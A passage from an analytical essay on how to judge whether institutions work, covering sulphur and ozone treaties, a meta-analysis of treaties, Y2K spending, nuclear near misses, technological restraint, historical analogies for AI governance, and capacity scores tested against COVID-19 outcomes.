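| Published figures | 41% | 49% | 62% | 0.38 |
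| Lower baseline | 35% | 49% | 62% | 0.52 |
| Higher baseline | 45% | 49% | 62% | 0.24 |
| Emissions would have stayed at the 1980 level | 0% | 49% | 62% | 0.79 |
| Damage rises in proportion to pollution | 41% | 49% | 76% | 0.23 |

Helm and Sprinz calculated the variant in the last row themselves and published a score of 0.24 for it. In their main version, damage rises with the square of the pollution above what the land can absorb, so each further cut in pollution prevents less damage.

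They report that the score changes by 0.05 when an input moves by one percentage point. That is right for the actual cut, but the figure for the baseline is closer to 0.03 if the optimum stays at 62. In their method, however, a higher baseline implies that governments cared more about the damage, which raises the optimum and pushes the score down further. The true range is therefore probably wider than 0.24 to 0.52. The baseline could easily be off by five or six points, since the estimates for most of the countries depend on one person's opinion.

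The national scores vary even more. Bulgaria cut its emissions by 31 per cent, against a baseline of 30 and an optimum of 73, so it scores close to zero. Finland cut its emissions by 79 per cent against an optimum of 64, so its score would be well above 1 if the paper did not cap it. The paper describes such countries as leaders, but the model's optimum for Finland may instead be wrong.

### Oran Young's criticism and the authors' reply

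Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental treaties, criticised the method in 2001. According to Hovi and colleagues, who were defending it, Young had several objections to the baseline. Some games have more than one Nash equilibrium, so the theory may not identify a single no-regime outcome. Young also thought that a Nash equilibrium leaves no room for cooperation, so the baseline gives the treaty credit for the limited cooperation that often happens without one. And a game between governments leaves out population, economic growth and new technology, which all affect pollution.

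He also objected to the optimum, which people can define differently. An economist might stop cutting pollution when cutting the next tonne would cost more than it saves, while an ecologist might insist on the level that forests can tolerate. The score also leaves out side effects and who pays, so a regime could score well and still do more harm than good.

Hovi and colleagues concede that multiple equilibria are a problem. On cooperation, they reply that the experts knew how far governments were already working together when the regime began, so the 41 per cent figure was not based on assuming that governments would never cooperate. They also deny that a Nash equilibrium requires selfish players. In experiments where people can keep money or put it into a common pool, purely selfish players would contribute nothing, but in a single round people typically contribute 40 to 60 per cent, perhaps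 because they care about something besides money.

They accept that the model leaves things out, but say that every theory in political science does, and quote Jon Elster's remark that "you can't beat something with nothing". Young himself suggested starting from the situation before the treaty, then studying the causes of later change to work out how much of it the treaty had produced. Without the study of causes, his method would amount to the 0.79 in the table.

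In the most important part of their reply, Hovi and colleagues concede that exact predictions are much harder than predictions of direction. They also say that a biased baseline does little harm when comparing a regime before and after a change in its rules, provided the bias is about the same both times. That seems right, and it makes the score useful for such comparisons. But it doesn't support the claim that the sulphur regime achieved 39 per cent of its potential, because that figure depends on the exact baseline.

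### States sign what they would have done anyway

In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) found that countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had "no discernible effect". They paid particular attention to the fact that countries choose whether to join, so the members are not a random sample.

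George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem for treaties in general in 1996. They argued that states may comply with their treaties because the treaties require so little. Other researchers had noticed that states nearly always comply, and some took this as good news about cooperation. Downs and colleagues called a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it, and high compliance with a shallow treaty is no evidence that it changed anything. This is a selection effect, since the states that sign already differ from those that don't. The same doubt applies to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because states that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign.

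Helm and Sprinz's own figures show how strong the effect could be for sulphur. The Helsinki Protocol required a cut of 30 per cent. Eight countries in both their study and Isaksen's main sample ratified it and all the later protocols on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and organic compounds: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The experts thought each of the eight would have cut by at least 55 per cent without any regime. Their baselines for Britain, Spain, Poland, Greece, Ireland and Portugal, which stayed out of the protocol, were all 30 per cent or lower, but their baseline for Romania, which also stayed out, was 65 per cent.

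The eight members of the protocol cut their emissions by an average of 71 per cent, and the seven non-members by 23 per cent. The experts estimated that without the protocol the cuts would have averaged 64 per cent for members and 17 per cent for non-members, so nearly all the difference between the two groups would have existed anyway.

The same figures suggest how Helm and Sprinz could find an effect where Ringquist and Kostadinova found none. Both groups did about 7 points better than their baselines. If that is right, the regime reduced pollution both in countries that joined the protocol and in countries that didn't, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the improvement. Helm and Sprinz mention a possible explanation from the political scientist Thomas Gehring, who thought the regime had mobilised domestic politics in Britain, Spain and Poland, which were outside the protocol.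 All three eventually cut their sulphur emissions by more than 30 per cent.

These are simple averages of opinions from experts who already knew who had signed. They cover 15 of the 25 countries, leaving out Germany and most of Eastern Europe. They show that the two results are compatible, but not that both are correct.

Later research has not settled the matter. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 and estimated that the Helsinki Protocol reduced emissions by about 3 per cent a year. To check that this was not chance, they randomly assigned imaginary protocols to countries 1,000 times and measured their apparent effects. But Isaksen reports that in the version published in 2011, they allowed each country its own straight or curved trend and found no significant effect. Isaksen thinks the trends caused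 this change. If a treaty makes emissions fall faster, a flexible curve fitted to the whole period will follow that fall, leaving little of it to attribute to the treaty.

Her own study used synthetic controls and worldwide data going back to 1970, but left out Germany and the countries most affected by the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 1990, the countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol had emissions 22 per cent lower than their synthetic controls. She also ran the procedure on countries that had not ratified, and the comparison showed that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. However, the database's compilers estimated the emissions from economic activity and assumed rates of pollution.

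The result also depends on the starting date. Isaksen began in 1980, the year from which the protocol measured its cuts, because governments might have acted in anticipation. When she began in 1987, the year the protocol came into force, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. Most of the difference between members and their twins had appeared by 1985, the year governments adopted the protocol. Governments may have cut emissions because they expected an agreement, or those already cutting may have been more willing to sign. Isaksen acknowledges the second explanation, but says that 1980 is the natural date for judging the whole framework that began with the 1979 convention. Emissions data can't easily separate the two explanations, but cabinet papers from the early 1980s might, if they showed ministers ordering cleaner power stations because of the negotiations.

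### The ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, so there is no comparison group for measuring its effect. The treaty and its later amendments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. To estimate what the treaty achieved, scientists simulate a "world avoided" in which emissions of CFCs and similar gases kept growing.

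Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) ran the best-known simulation in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, using a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry and climate. In the model, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing by 2058 through the kind of chemistry that already produces the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States.

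A 2021 study led by Paul Young added the effect on plants. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate change*, by the UN Environment Programme's scientific panel, summarises the results. Without the Montreal Protocol, harmful ultraviolet radiation would have risen by about 400 per cent over the century, and the damage to plants would have left them storing 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by 2100. This would have added 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air, enough to warm the world by another 0.5 to 1.0 °C. The panel warns that these estimates are very uncertain.

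The counterfactual depends on atmospheric physics and also on how much CFC people would have gone on producing, which the modellers had to assume. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* describes Newman and colleagues' scenario as uncontrolled growth in chlorine of 3 per cent a year through 2065. Growth at that rate from 1987 to 2065 amounts to a tenfold increase. At 1.5 per cent the increase would be only threefold, and the collapse would presumably come much later, if at all.

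Steady growth for so long also seems unlikely because some governments would probably have restricted the gases on their own, and substitutes would probably have replaced them. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the treaty. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded in 1997 that the CFC cuts looked more like what governments would have chosen separately than like the result of full cooperation. Pressure to act would also have grown as skin cancer rates climbed and the ozone layer visibly thinned. The paper's title is about what would have happened if nobody had regulated CFCs, not what would have happened without a treaty.

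The treaty was still important. A country that banned CFCs alone would have paid the whole cost and shared the benefit with everyone else, so some would have waited. The temptation to cheat also remains when substitutes exist. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* reports that the decline of CFC-11, one of the main gases, unexpectedly slowed after 2012, partly because of new emissions from eastern China, long after alternatives had become available. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so a delay in phasing them out does lasting damage. If countries would have phased them out separately by, say, 2015, the treaty's benefit is preventing the damage from the extra emissions before then. That benefit could still be very large, but it would not include preventing the collapse of 2058.

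NASA Earth Observatory quotes Richard Stolarski, a co-author of the simulation, who said he had not expected the protocol to work so well but had been "pretty naive about the politics". A better estimate of the treaty's effect would have to predict how those politics would have developed without it, and nobody can check that prediction against observations of the ozone hole.

### Pooling studies of many treaties

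Because single treaties are so hard to judge, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the evidence is clearer for many treaties together. Steven Hoffman says in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the impact of a treaty. They combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies.

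Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman add that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

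The team also studied treaty design. Outside trade and finance, the only feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no apparent difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

There are several reasons to be more cautious. Studies of child labour, sulphur and tariffs have no common unit, so the team converted their results into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. It measures how confidently a study can rule out zero effect, not how much good the treaty did. A treaty that cut emissions by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.25, has a Z-statistic of 4. One that cut them by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 10, has a Z-statistic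 of only 2, although its effect is probably far larger. Trade treaties may score well partly because economists have detailed records of trade.

Pooling studies can't correct a bad baseline either. A reviewer could count the Helsinki Protocol as a failure or a success, depending on whether they used Ringquist and Kostadinova's study or Isaksen's. If many studies compare members with non-members whose behaviour the treaty also changed, they will all underestimate its effect, and averaging them will give a precise but wrong answer. The team anticipated part of this problem. Their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, proposed comparing results by study design because the method might affect the size of the estimates.

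Poirier and Hoffman found that studies measuring a treaty's effect from the date of signing reported larger effects than those measuring it from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. This is plausible, but governments that had already begun to change might also have been the first to sign. Isaksen's starting date is ambiguous in the same way.

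Young (2011) read the evidence on environmental treaties more favourably. His literature review, *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, concluded that these regimes can and do make a difference, though often together with other causes, and recommended combining several methods. It conflicts less with Hoffman's review than it seems to, because a few successes among many weak treaties could leave the average effect close to zero. That average is not much use to someone deciding whether to sign a particular treaty.

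The enforcement result is probably the most useful to people designing new institutions, but it too may reflect selection. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to follow, so members of those treaties would tend to be more likely to comply even if nobody ever imposed a penalty. Testing this would require comparing similar states that faced similar problems under treaties that differed mainly in their penalties, and such cases are rare.

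## Why the historical record misleads

General claims about institutions depend on a collection of cases, which can mislead even if every case is accurate. Prevented disasters look like false alarms, and nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone. Technologies that nobody built are easy to overlook. Writers also choose which of the remaining technologies to compare with AI.

### The Year 2000 problem

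Early programmers saved expensive computer storage by writing years with two digits, so 1998 became 98. As 2000 approached, engineers warned that many programs would read 00 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears that power and water supplies would fail and that bank records would disappear, wiping out savings and debts. Governments and companies spent years checking and repairing their systems, and very little happened when the date arrived.

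Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives an official estimate of about $100 billion for American government and business. It also cites two worldwide estimates, $320 billion from the research firm IDC and $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist. The committee collected reports of hundreds of faults, none of which caused serious disruption. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and the 911 emergency number had problems in several places.

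Successful prevention tends to look unnecessary because the harm never appears, a problem known as the prevention paradox. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the same phrase for a different problem, that a measure can do a population a lot of good while offering each person very little.) The paradox tends to make people judge institutions too harshly, because they remember what prevention cost but never see the disaster it averted. But people who know about the paradox can make the opposite mistake and credit prevention whenever nothing goes wrong. New Year's Day 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K repairs averted a catastrophe or there was none to avert.

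One way to tell these apart is to look at people who made few repairs. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points out that Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and that many small firms and schools weren't ready either. They had few problems, if any. He concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that most organisations should have repaired faults as they appeared ("fix on failure"), except in a few critical systems that have to run continuously.

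Defenders of the spending have several explanations for why the laggards fared well. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that countries with older computers should have had more faults, because old programs were most likely to use two-digit years.

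The Senate committee thought that outsiders had underestimated how much work the late starters did in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from countries that had started earlier. Some turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* similarly argues that software patches, which suppliers distributed worldwide, protected people who had made no preparations.

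If that is right, Italy is a poor comparison for the same reason that Norway's neighbours were a poor comparison for Norway. Italy spent little while other countries spent a lot, so its experience can't show what would have happened if everyone had spent little. Quiggin replies that Australia could have copied Italy and saved its money. That is a good argument against some of Australia's spending, but somebody still had to write the patches.

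The organisations that did least to prepare also tended to have the least at stake. Before the date change, the US Department of Commerce judged that energy, finance, telecommunications and transport were the best prepared. It expected faults in schools, health care and small firms to be fairly easy to fix and to have limited effects outside those organisations. We can therefore infer little about what would have happened to an unprepared bank from a school that ignored the problem without harm.

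Some failures were also hidden. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international website, although the committee found reliable news reports of incidents in those countries. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Embarrassment could explain why small faults, such as a faulty invoice, went unreported, but it could hardly have hidden a disaster such as a national blackout.

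Test results are better evidence than comparisons between countries. In late 1998, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, which are built into machines such as lifts, to fail. Tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Much of the fear about lifts and aircraft was therefore mistaken. But the bug did affect other systems. Surveys before the date change found that it had already caused faults at over 70 per cent of companies, and the public noticed almost none of them. This supports Quiggin's view that firms could usually fix such faults quickly.

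In *Y2K*, Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later and found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. A software engineer replied that his team had found faults affecting laboratories that test samples for millions of patients in Queensland, where a backlog of perishable samples could have caused harm. Quiggin, who had sat on the board of an organisation that mostly produced reports, remembered advice to check the microwave ovens, and both were probably right about their own workplaces.

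IDC interviewed 10,000 companies to estimate how much of the spending on the millennium bug was wasted. Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers* reports that IDC put the waste at $66 billion to $76 billion, between a fifth and a quarter of its estimate of total spending. By that estimate, most of the money was well spent, though the waste was still enormous. However, companies may be reluctant to admit that they wasted money, and they may not know what would have failed without the work.

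Better figures are unlikely to appear. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* says that the Senate report avoided a deep inquiry into the spending and that no other government, private or academic body had looked into it since. Quiggin attributes this to lopsided incentives. Officials who recommended fewer repairs would have been blamed for any failure, while those who recommended more could always say that the repairs had worked.

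### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Surviving a danger tends to make people judge institutions more favourably. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, counts the non-use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945 among the "unequivocal successes" of nuclear governance. The outcome is good, but it is weaker evidence that the risk was low than it seems.

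If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 44 per cent, by the same calculation as for the laboratory regulator. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be 92 per cent. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one. Someone who had thought the two risks equally likely should now be 68 per cent confident of the lower one. The record is much stronger evidence against very high risks, since at 5 per cent a year the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would be under 2 per cent.

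Near misses provide more information. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

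These incidents suggest that the world was lucky, but in both cases somebody stopped the mistake. Estimating a yearly risk from such incidents requires knowing how likely each was to lead to war. If there have been ten since 1945, each with a one in twenty chance of causing a nuclear war, the average risk from them was about 0.6 per cent a year. If each had a one in two hundred chance, the risk was about 0.06 per cent a year. Historians can't measure these chances, and they may not know about all the incidents. Arkhipov's part in the crisis, for example, became widely known only about forty years later.

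Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the record has a deeper flaw. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so people will always find that their own past contains no such event. Suppose a catastrophe had a probability P of happening during some past period, and that observers had a probability Q of surviving it. Among the possible histories that still contain observers, the share that includes the catastrophe is:

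PQ / (PQ + 1 − P)

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, the share is about 9 per cent. Observers who treated their past as a fair sample would underestimate the probability of the catastrophe by a factor of between five and six. As Q approaches zero, so does the share, however dangerous the world has been. The paper deals mainly with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

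The philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that this bias exists in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). A story by the philosopher John Leslie helps explain why someone might agree with Thomas. Fifty marksmen in a firing squad all miss their prisoner. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, because he was much more likely to survive if they did. Similarly, humanity was more likely to survive to 2026 in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so its survival is some evidence of safety.

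The disagreement is about whether people should take their own existence for granted before weighing the evidence or count it as part of the evidence. It matters a lot for catastrophes that would kill everyone, but much less for nuclear war, which many people would probably survive. If there were a 90 per cent chance that somebody would be left to study the record, accepting the anthropic shadow argument would reduce the support for the safer world only from 2.08:1 to 1.98:1.

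Even if the risk of nuclear war has been low, institutions may not be the reason. Leaders who feared retaliation might have been just as cautious without treaties, hotlines or inspectors.

### Technologies that nobody built

People who argue that nobody can stop a useful technology usually cite technologies that exist. This biases judgments against institutions, because a government that stops a technology early leaves little evidence of having done so. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas made this argument in "Paths Untaken" (2022) and suggested that deliberate restraint has been more common than people think.

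AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for examples. Its technological temptations project collects cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back or went slowly. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger:

- **Geoengineering.** Measures such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners had effectively prevented research.
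- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it. In the United States, according to Korzekwa, safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until several had already been approved.

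The project collected cases of restraint, so it can show that restraint happens but not how often. Three cases would suggest that restraint is common if there were only five tempting technologies, but rare if there were 500. Restraint may also be a mistake, and Korzekwa thinks today's nuclear safety rules are a grave one. If so, they show that a society can enforce a limit, but also that it can choose the wrong one.

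His biggest doubt is whether anyone was tempted. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more from it, since demand was not changing quickly. If nobody with the power to act stood to gain, we can learn little from the delay about how well rules hold when people are tempted. But drug companies pay billions of dollars a year for trials, and governments have their own reasons to want an epidemic to end.

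One way to tell restraint from lack of demand is to look at places with weaker rules. France built nuclear plants and Italy banned them, which suggests that Italy's ban had some effect. Another way is to look at what happens when an obstacle disappears. Scientists had largely avoided geoengineering until Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of geoengineering papers had grown more than twentyfold. This suggests that a taboo had held researchers back, although Crutzen's paper may also have created some of the interest.

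Sometimes a government gives up a technology partly out of restraint and partly because it has little need for it. In May 1964, American engineers successfully tested a nuclear-powered engine for a low-flying cruise missile, and that July the government cancelled the programme, Project Pluto. The missile would have spread radioactive exhaust along its route, and officials worried that it was too provocative. But ballistic missiles could already reach the same targets, so giving it up was easy. Pluto is therefore not strong evidence that governments can refuse a weapon they badly want.

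Restraint can also cause a lack of demand. Korzekwa reports that nuclear plants became cheaper as more were built until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to raise costs. Builders then had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, because fewer were being built. An investor who rejects nuclear power today because of its price may be responding to restrictions from fifty years ago.

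### How the choice of cases changes the verdict

Anyone drawing lessons for AI has to decide which older technologies it resembles. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to apply parts of their governance to AI, but also because he wanted technologies that differed from one another. This is a sensible way to examine proposals, but it favours technologies that somebody seriously tried to govern.

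He draws a different lesson from each case. Nuclear governance had mixed results, but far fewer states acquired the bomb than American officials had feared in the 1960s. The early internet might be the best example of private companies and researchers taking the lead with government support. American controls on encryption are a cautionary tale. Genetic engineering includes both a success and a failure.

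Vermeer doesn't turn these into a general score, and it is easy to see why. The same four technologies can give almost opposite results, depending on which episode stands for each:

| Technology | A favourable episode | An unfavourable episode |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons | States failed to agree on international control in the 1940s |
| Internet | The US government funded it, then let private bodies set the standards | Vermeer describes drawbacks but no outright failure |
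| Encryption | Officials and researchers agreed on limited security reviews around 1979 | Later export controls weakened security and probably hurt American firms |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists observed a voluntary pause in the 1970s until they had agreed safety rules | A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 |

Someone could report four successes out of four or three failures, depending on whether they used only the favourable episodes or only the unfavourable ones. Some entries are also open to dispute. The pause in genetic engineering has its own prevention paradox, since the lack of a disaster could mean that the safety rules worked or that the experiments were safer than scientists feared.

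Defining failure as a breach of rules also misses the cases where institutions did worst because they made no rules at all. Vermeer, for example, defines a governance failure as an outcome widely considered adverse that results from a breach of existing controls. Leaded petrol before 1958 would hardly count under that definition, because no state had adopted the proposed regulations.

Vermeer's conclusions about AI depend on how the technology develops. If dangerous AI needs expensive equipment that inspectors can track, nuclear governance is a useful model, and if the risks are small, internet governance is a better one. If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, he prefers the approach used for genetic engineering and warns against repeating the encryption controls. A government therefore can't use his report to choose a model until it has settled how dangerous and how controllable AI is,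 and much of the disagreement about AI is over those questions.

Even the history of a single technology can suggest different lessons, depending on which part researchers study. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Studies of the 1940s mostly yield warnings, because scientists' attempts at secrecy had limited success and the plan for international control collapsed. Studies of safety regulation at nuclear power plants are quite optimistic. Researchers have also shifted over time from the early years of the bomb to the later treaties and regulators, so the lessons they draw from the same history may change.

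Many critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology because AI is software, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when two technologies differ. It can provide concepts such as deterrence, help identify approaches that are unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help to estimate how often institutions succeed, because there is only one nuclear history, as some of the works she reviewed acknowledge.

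Hindsight also makes that history look simpler than it was. Elisabeth Röhrlich is a historian who has studied the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she rejects the idea that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where that line was. Several of the people who built the system of nuclear controls also doubted that they could stop the bomb from spreading. AI may look harder to govern than nuclear technology partly because nobody knows yet how it will turn out.

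### Checks against each bias

The prevention paradox is easiest to deal with before the danger passes. Officials can write down what they expect to fail without action and test it. In 1999, an organisation could have run an unrepaired copy of its payroll system with the clock set to January 2000 to see whether it still paid people. Such a test would not show how failures might spread between organisations, but it would be much better evidence of whether repairs were needed than an uneventful New Year after the repairs. For dangers that nobody can test safely, the next best evidence is a log of the faults that inspectors found and corrected.

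For rare catastrophes, it helps to ask how much more likely a clean record would be if the risk were low than if it were high. The absence of nuclear war would have to continue until about 2199 to favour a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by ten to one. Nobody can wait that long, so investigators should study smaller failures that leave plenty of witnesses, such as false alarms and safety devices that don't work. They should count failures that one safeguard stopped as well as those that got past several.

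A fair study of restraint would begin with proposals made before anyone knew which would succeed. For example, a researcher could list every missile project that the US Air Force funded in 1955 and find out what happened to each. For each cancelled project, the researcher would check whether it worked, whether its supporters still wanted it and whether something cheaper had replaced it. This would give a rate of restraint, though it would miss ideas that people were too cautious to propose.

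When comparing technologies, researchers should decide which cases to include, and what counts as success, before they look at the outcomes. They should include technologies that nobody tried to govern. They can then leave out one case at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. If removing the internet turns a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one, the argument depends on that single case.

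## Capacity scores and the test of COVID-19

Researchers can set their criteria before they see the outcomes by scoring every government and waiting for a crisis. Several organisations publish such scores, most of which measure state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In October 2019, one group published a score for epidemic readiness, at about the time the virus that causes COVID-19 began to spread.

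### What goes into a capacity score

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators cover more than 200 economies from 1996 onwards. According to *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the Bank collects no new data for them but draws more than 400 indicators from 35 sources, of which 14 are surveys of households or firms and 21 are expert assessments. The Bank sorts the indicators into six dimensions. The closest to state capacity is "government effectiveness", which covers how people perceive public services, the civil service, policymaking and implementation, and the credibility of the government's decisions.

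To combine the sources, the Bank first converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. A 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, for example, becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.33. It then averages each source's answers within a dimension, so that sources with more questions don't get more influence. Finally, a statistical model treats each source as a mix of the true quality of government and error, and estimates what the sources have in common. Like any average of opinions, this method can't remove an error that most of the sources share, such as rating rich countries too highly.

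Kurtz and Schrank argued in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions* that these indicators are probably the best case for measuring governance by perceptions, so if the indicators fail, the whole approach needs rethinking. They had also presented evidence that short-term economic growth drives the perceptions. The indicators' creators replied to this "sweeping critique" (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2006, *Growth and Governance*).

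More recent evidence gives the critics some support. Marginal Revolution's *Growth Experiences and Trust in Government* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quotes the abstract of a paper that used surveys of 3.3 million people in 166 countries. People who had lived through faster growth trusted their governments more and thought they performed better, and recent growth mattered most. These ratings could be accurate if good government causes growth, but living through a boom probably raises them too. The researchers compared people born at different times, and people of different ages in one country are mostly judging the same government. The paper doesn't show that experts, who supply most of the Bank's sources, react in the same way, though the Bank accepts that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions.

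Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, built an index of state capacity that relies less on opinion. Some of its 21 indicators, which cover 1960 to 2015, are expert ratings, but others are facts such as how often a country holds a census, how many police officers it has, and how much of its tax revenue comes from income tax, which is hard to collect. They left out results such as infant mortality because a high rate may mean that a government gave health a low priority rather than that it couldn't do better.

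They expected to find three kinds of capacity: raising revenue, using force and running an administration. When they tried to estimate more than one kind, their model did not produce a stable result, so they gave each country a single score for each year. They acknowledge that states differ in what they do best, but a single score necessarily hides those differences.

This index has a correlation of 0.91 with the World Bank's score for government effectiveness. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no straight-line relationship.) The two indices share some underlying sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is accurate. The correlation with national income per head, on a logarithmic scale, is 0.79, so income can account for about 62 per cent of the variation in the scores (0.79 squared). Rich countries can afford skilled officials, capable governments may help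 countries become rich, and raters may assume that a rich country is well run. The correlation alone can't separate these explanations.

The best evidence for the index comes from an experiment by other researchers, who posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the postal services to return them. About 60 per cent came back. Hanson and Sigman's scores run from about −2.3 to 3. Among countries with similar incomes, those scoring one point higher returned about 21 percentage points more of their letters, and did so about 69 days sooner. These results do not depend on experts' opinions of the postal services. But returning letters is routine, and governments had no comparable practice with a new virus.

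### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the Global Health Security Index of October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions covered prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms and the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness. The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

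Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested whether countries with higher scores found their first case sooner and had fewer deaths. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases brought by travellers from China. The median time from 31 December 2019 to a country's first reported case was 26 days in the best-prepared group, 30 in the middle group and 27 in the least prepared group, which contained only two countries. The number of infected air passengers expected from China predicted the date of a country's first case much better than the country's score did.

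The results for deaths were worse. By 1 July 2020, the correlation between a country's score and its deaths per million was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more deaths. Age explained part of this. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths, and once Haider and colleagues allowed for age and other differences, the score was not significantly associated with deaths. The World Health Organization's own assessment of preparedness, whose scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the index, predicted deaths no better.

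Most later studies seemed to confirm this. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of deaths. Seven found more deaths where scores were higher, three found fewer, and three found no significant link, with one study counted twice because its result changed over time. But many of these studies used official death counts from the first year, so they could all share the same error.

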